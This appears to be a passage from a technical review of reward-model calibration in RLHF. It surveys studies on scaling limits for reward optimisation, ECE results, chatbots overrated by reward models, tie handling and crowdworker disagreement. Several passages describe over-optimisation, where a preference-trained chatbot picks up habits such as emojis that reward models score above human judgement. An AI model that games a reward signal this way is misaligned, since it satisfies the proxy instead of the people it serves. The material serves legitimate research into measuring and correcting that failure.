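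Another approach is to retrain the reward model periodically on old comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that this improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting can't help much with responses unlike any that people have compared.

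### How much optimisation the data can support

More comparisons also allow more optimisation, but the allowance grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the problem as choosing among responses whose true qualities follow a bell curve, using M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. They prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

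√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M limits the real improvement, where M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.7 nats of useful optimisation.

To test the dependence on M, they trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach. For the smallest reward models, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. Log M itself explained 99.0%, so the evidence that the peak grows slowly with M is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

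Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy and did no reinforcement learning. For the 140,000 comparisons in Bai and colleagues' static dataset, log M is about 12, far below the 100 nats that their policies could approach. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses many more nats than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so this gap doesn't mean the policies went eight times too far.

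### Calibration measured during training

These experiments all track the quality of the policy or compare one score with another. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured calibration on a policy's responses as it trained. Their reward was a language model's estimate of the probability that a maths answer was correct, so the test concerns correctness, not human preference. They calibrated the estimates on 1,024 answers from other language models and did not recalibrate them afterwards.

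Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the ECE was 0.074, and the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy throughout. The calibration did not hold on harder problems. In a second run, which used only problems that the policy mostly failed at the start, the average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to such problems.

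## Are later reward models calibrated, and to whose preferences?

Later tests have confirmed that a reward model can be well calibrated on held-out pairs from its own dataset. Other results are mixed and hard to compare, because researchers have checked the models' probabilities against different things: people's choices, answers that a benchmark marks as correct, and quality labels made partly by AI. A model that looks calibrated overall can still badly overrate particular chatbots. It can also be calibrated to a small group of people whose choices differ from other people's.

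### The same data with newer models

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, came closest to repeating the original test. They trained reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on either the helpfulness or the red-teaming data from Bai et al., then compared the models' predictions with crowdworkers' choices on about 2,300 held-out pairs of each kind. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.6% to 2.3%. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 1.5% by chance on a test of this size, so these results agree well with the 2022 finding.

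Training one model on five datasets made calibration worse than training separate models. The datasets were helpfulness pairs, red-teaming pairs, summaries, answers based on web searches, and conversations from the OpenAssistant project. At 7 billion parameters, the separate models had an average ECE of 3.3% and the combined model had 5.7%, although the combined model was slightly more accurate. Most of the combined model's error came from the last three datasets. Its ECE was 1.8% on helpfulness pairs and 3.9% on red-teaming pairs, which implies an average of about 7.6% on the other three.

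Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models handle mixed data better. Their results support this for accuracy but not for calibration. Mixing the datasets raised ECE by 1.8 points in the smallest model and by 2.9 points in a 13-billion-parameter model. They had more success with a training method that adjusts each dataset's weight from batch to batch to limit conflicts between datasets. At 7 billion parameters, it reduced the average ECE from 5.7% to 4.6% with almost no change in accuracy.

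They attribute the poor calibration to extreme scores, which would make a model over-confident. Bai et al. had found slight under-confidence in their own mixture. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the mixtures were different and ECE doesn't show whether a model is over- or under-confident. The evidence for the explanation is weak, however. On helpfulness pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model trained only on helpfulness data produced more outlying score gaps than the combined model (296 versus 276), yet it was better calibrated.

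*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses Anthropic's helpfulness data, but it uses "calibrated" in a different sense. A response's calibrated reward is the share of a reference model's responses to the same prompt that it outscores, with ties counting as half. A response with a calibrated reward of 0.9 beats 90% of the alternatives according to the reward model. This calculation doesn't use human choices, so scores can be uncalibrated in this sense and still predict people's choices perfectly. Converting scores to calibrated rewards would distort the probabilities that Bai et al. studied, because two calibrated rewards differ by at most 1 and the logistic formula could therefore never predict more than 73%.

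### Other standards of comparison

Researchers tested two reward models from 2026 against labels other than ordinary human choices. *WildReward* uses a benchmark that marks one of two responses as better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a model that gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, and tests it against quality labels.

| Reward model | Checked against | ECE |
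|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, one dataset | Crowdworkers' choices (Bai et al. data) | 0.6–2.3% |
| Zeng and colleagues, five datasets | Crowdworkers' choices (Bai et al. data) | 1.4–3.9% |
| *WildReward*, rescaled | Benchmark's preferred answers | 2.8% |
| ArmoRM, an earlier model tested in *WildReward* | Benchmark's preferred answers | 8.8% |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Quality labels verified by GPT-4o and people | 5.2% |

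*WildReward*'s low ECE depends on the rescaling and doesn't show that its raw scores are calibrated. Those scores run from 1 to 4, so a gap of 0.2 is fairly large, but the logistic formula would give the model only a 55% chance of being right at that gap. It was right on 87% of pairs with gaps above 0.2, and the rescaling corrected this mismatch.

The ordinal model had an ECE of 5.2%, compared with 26.7% for the baseline. However, the baseline is named only as Qwen-2.5-32B, which appears to be the underlying language model before any training as a reward model. The test also suited the ordinal model because it grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good, the same kind of labels the developers had used to train it. A version trained without those labels had an ECE of 10.6%. The developers also trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry model for comparison but reported only its accuracy, so we don't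 know whether ordinal ratings improve calibration over the usual method.

Thies and colleagues ran a broader test, using the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Most prompts in this benchmark come with four responses, one of them correct. To get probabilities, they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items. In this model, a response's chance of coming first is its strength divided by the total strength of all four. A response that scores 2 points above three equally scored alternatives has a 71% chance of coming first, compared with 88% against a single alternative.

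Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for spotting responses that fail to address the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in those last two areas a small mistake can make a whole response wrong, so a model's confidence is a less reliable guide to correctness. The correlation can't be perfect, because a model that scores every response equally is calibrated but can't tell good responses from bad ones.

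A model usually can't be calibrated both to people's choices and to correct answers. Suppose that people shown a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem pick the right one 75% of the time, because the mistake is hard to spot. A reward model calibrated to their choices should predict 75%. On a benchmark that always counts the right solution as the winner, that model would be under-confident by 25 points. Developers can use the benchmark to check whether the score is a good guide to correctness, but not to confirm or refute what Bai et al. reported.

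### Reward models that overrate particular chatbots

In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared reward models with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The votes give each chatbot an Elo score, and the scores of two chatbots imply how often one beats the other. To calculate the win rate a reward model predicts for the same pair, Zhu and colleagues had the model score both chatbots' answers to a set of prompts, converted each score gap into a probability, and averaged the probabilities.

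Across many chatbots, average reward scores rose with Elo scores for all five of the reward models they studied. But some chatbots scored far higher than their votes justified. The worst case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small chatbot that had undergone additional training on preferences. The mismatch measure was

|predicted win rate − Elo win rate| / max(Elo win rate, 1 − Elo win rate)

For this chatbot against GPT-4o-mini, the mismatch ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across the five reward models. The denominator is at least one half, so a mismatch of 0.64 means the predicted win rate was at least 32 percentage points too high.

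The reward model with the 0.64 mismatch, a version of Skywork-Reward, had a much smaller mismatch on most other chatbots. It was 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.16 for Gemma-2-9b-it, the same Gemma chatbot without the extra preference training. This suggests that the extra training taught the chatbot habits that reward models score more highly than people do, as over-optimisation would. Emojis may be one such habit. In comparisons between this chatbot and GPT-4o-mini, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the answers Skywork-Reward scored higher as in those it scored lower.

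An overall calibration test could easily miss an error confined to one chatbot. The mismatch also varied by subject, from 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions. Zhu and colleagues corrected the error by subtracting a constant from the overrated chatbot's scores until its average win rate matched the votes, then retraining the reward model on the corrected choices. This also reduced the mismatch for two chatbots they had not used in the correction. The comparison is inexact because the prompts were not the ones Arena users had written, but this difference is unlikely to explain an error of 32 points.

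### Equally good responses

A reward model should give equally good responses the same or similar scores. Bai et al. could not test this with their 2022 data, because they had dropped the pairs on which workers had no clear preference. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, tested it with a part of RewardBench 2 in which a prompt can have several correct answers. They counted scores as equal if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt. By this standard, four popular reward models gave equally good answers equal scores only 35–45% of the time, although they scored good answers above bad ones 93–99% of the time.

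One prompt asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah won the men's doubles, so both names are correct. One reward model scored Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3. Taken literally, this gap means people would prefer Djokovic as the answer at odds of about 66 million to one. The model also scored Farah slightly below Jack Sock, who won no title there that year.

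These responses are equally correct, but people may still prefer one. If 80% of people would choose Djokovic because they recognise the name, a calibrated preference model should predict 80%. Viswanathan and colleagues regard such preferences as a flaw in the ratings and want a reward model to ignore them. That is a reasonable aim for a reward, but it differs from calibration to people's choices. Odds of 66 million to one would be wrong for either aim.

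Treating small gaps as ties helps only up to a point. In a simplified model from Viswanathan and colleagues, quality comes in steps, and each score carries random noise of up to half a step in either direction. If gaps smaller than ε steps count as ties, the share of true ties that the model recognises is

ε(2 − ε)

and the share of one-step differences that it still gets right is

1 − ε²/2

The model's average accuracy on ties and differences is highest at ε = 2/3, where it recognises 89% of the ties but gets only 78% of the differences right. With ε = 0 it would get every difference right but recognise no ties. A reward model can therefore rank good responses above bad ones perfectly and still give different scores to equally good ones. Grouping nearby scores made the four real reward models better at recognising ties but worse at telling good answers from bad.

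### Twenty crowdworkers

Whether a model matches human choices depends on which humans made them. In Bai et al.'s project, about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers selected workers mainly by spot-checking their writing, and did not filter them by how often they agreed with anyone else. The researchers' own judgements agreed with the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time.

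Held-out pairs come mostly from the same few workers as the training pairs. A good calibration plot therefore shows that a model can predict these workers' choices in new conversations, but not that it can predict anyone else's. A more demanding test would hold out every comparison made by some of the workers and check whether the model is still calibrated on those comparisons.

The preference models agreed with crowdworkers about 72% of the time, more often than the researchers did. This could happen because a model can learn which response is more popular. If opinion divided 75 to 25 on every pair of responses, two people picked at random would agree about 63% of the time, but a model that always picked the more popular response would agree with a random person 75% of the time. Two people would also agree about 63% of the time if everyone agreed on a quarter of the pairs and chose at random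 on the rest. Or the researchers may have had different standards from the crowdworkers, such as caring more about whether a web link works. We can't tell which explanation is right from the agreement rate alone.

Data from more people seems to help. *WildReward* compared training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the reward models trained on more users were consistently more accurate. But users often complained when a chatbot refused an improper request, and the developers changed 572 of the resulting labels, about 0.3% of the 186,000 training examples, where they judged the refusal to be correct. The model is therefore deliberately not calibrated to what those users wanted. With the change, the smaller model scored the refusal higher in 90.4% of test cases where refusing was right, compared with 28.5% without it.

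### When people disagree about a pair

One label per pair can't show how divided people are, but a second independent label for each pair would show it on average. If opinion splits 70 to 30 on every pair, two people will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 100% if opinion is unanimous. Measuring the split on one particular pair takes many more labels. Even with 25 people, an observed share of 70% is typically off by about 9 points by chance.

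*Diverging Preferences* (2024) used datasets with several labels per pair to study disagreements between labellers. Most seemed to come from unclear requests, different tastes in style, or different views on when a chatbot should refuse, rather than from careless labelling. Standard Bradley–Terry reward models could not distinguish a unanimous choice from a majority choice on a divisive pair. A model calibrated to each pair's split of opinion would give the preferred response a probability of nearly 100% in the first case and perhaps 65% in the second.

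Disagreement can also make it impossible for one set of scores to fit all the preference rates. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them C, B, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. Because score gaps add up in a Bradley–Terry model, one that matches the first two figures has to predict 69% for the third, however much data it is trained on.

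In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) propose using several reward functions instead of one. The reward functions are pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share that rank one response higher matches the share of people who prefer it. In the example above, ten reward functions could meet this standard exactly if six ranked the responses one way and four the other.

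A single reward function that only picks winners can't do this, because it sides entirely with one response. If a share q of people prefer A, the closest it can get is to side with the majority, which leaves a squared error of

min(q, 1 − q)²

When preferences split 70–30, the error is at least 30 percentage points, or 0.09 when squared. This minimum applies when developers use the scores only to pick a winner, as in best-of-n sampling, but not to the probabilities that Bai et al. tested, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

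In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent judgements for each example in a set of open-ended requests. Reward models followed human ratings less closely when the responses were of similar overall quality but individual raters disagreed about them. The paper uses "calibration" to mean how well scores track average ratings, so the result isn't an ECE. Still, it suggests that the choice between two good answers may depend more on who is judging, which could be another reason why Bai et al. saw accuracy fall among high-scoring responses.
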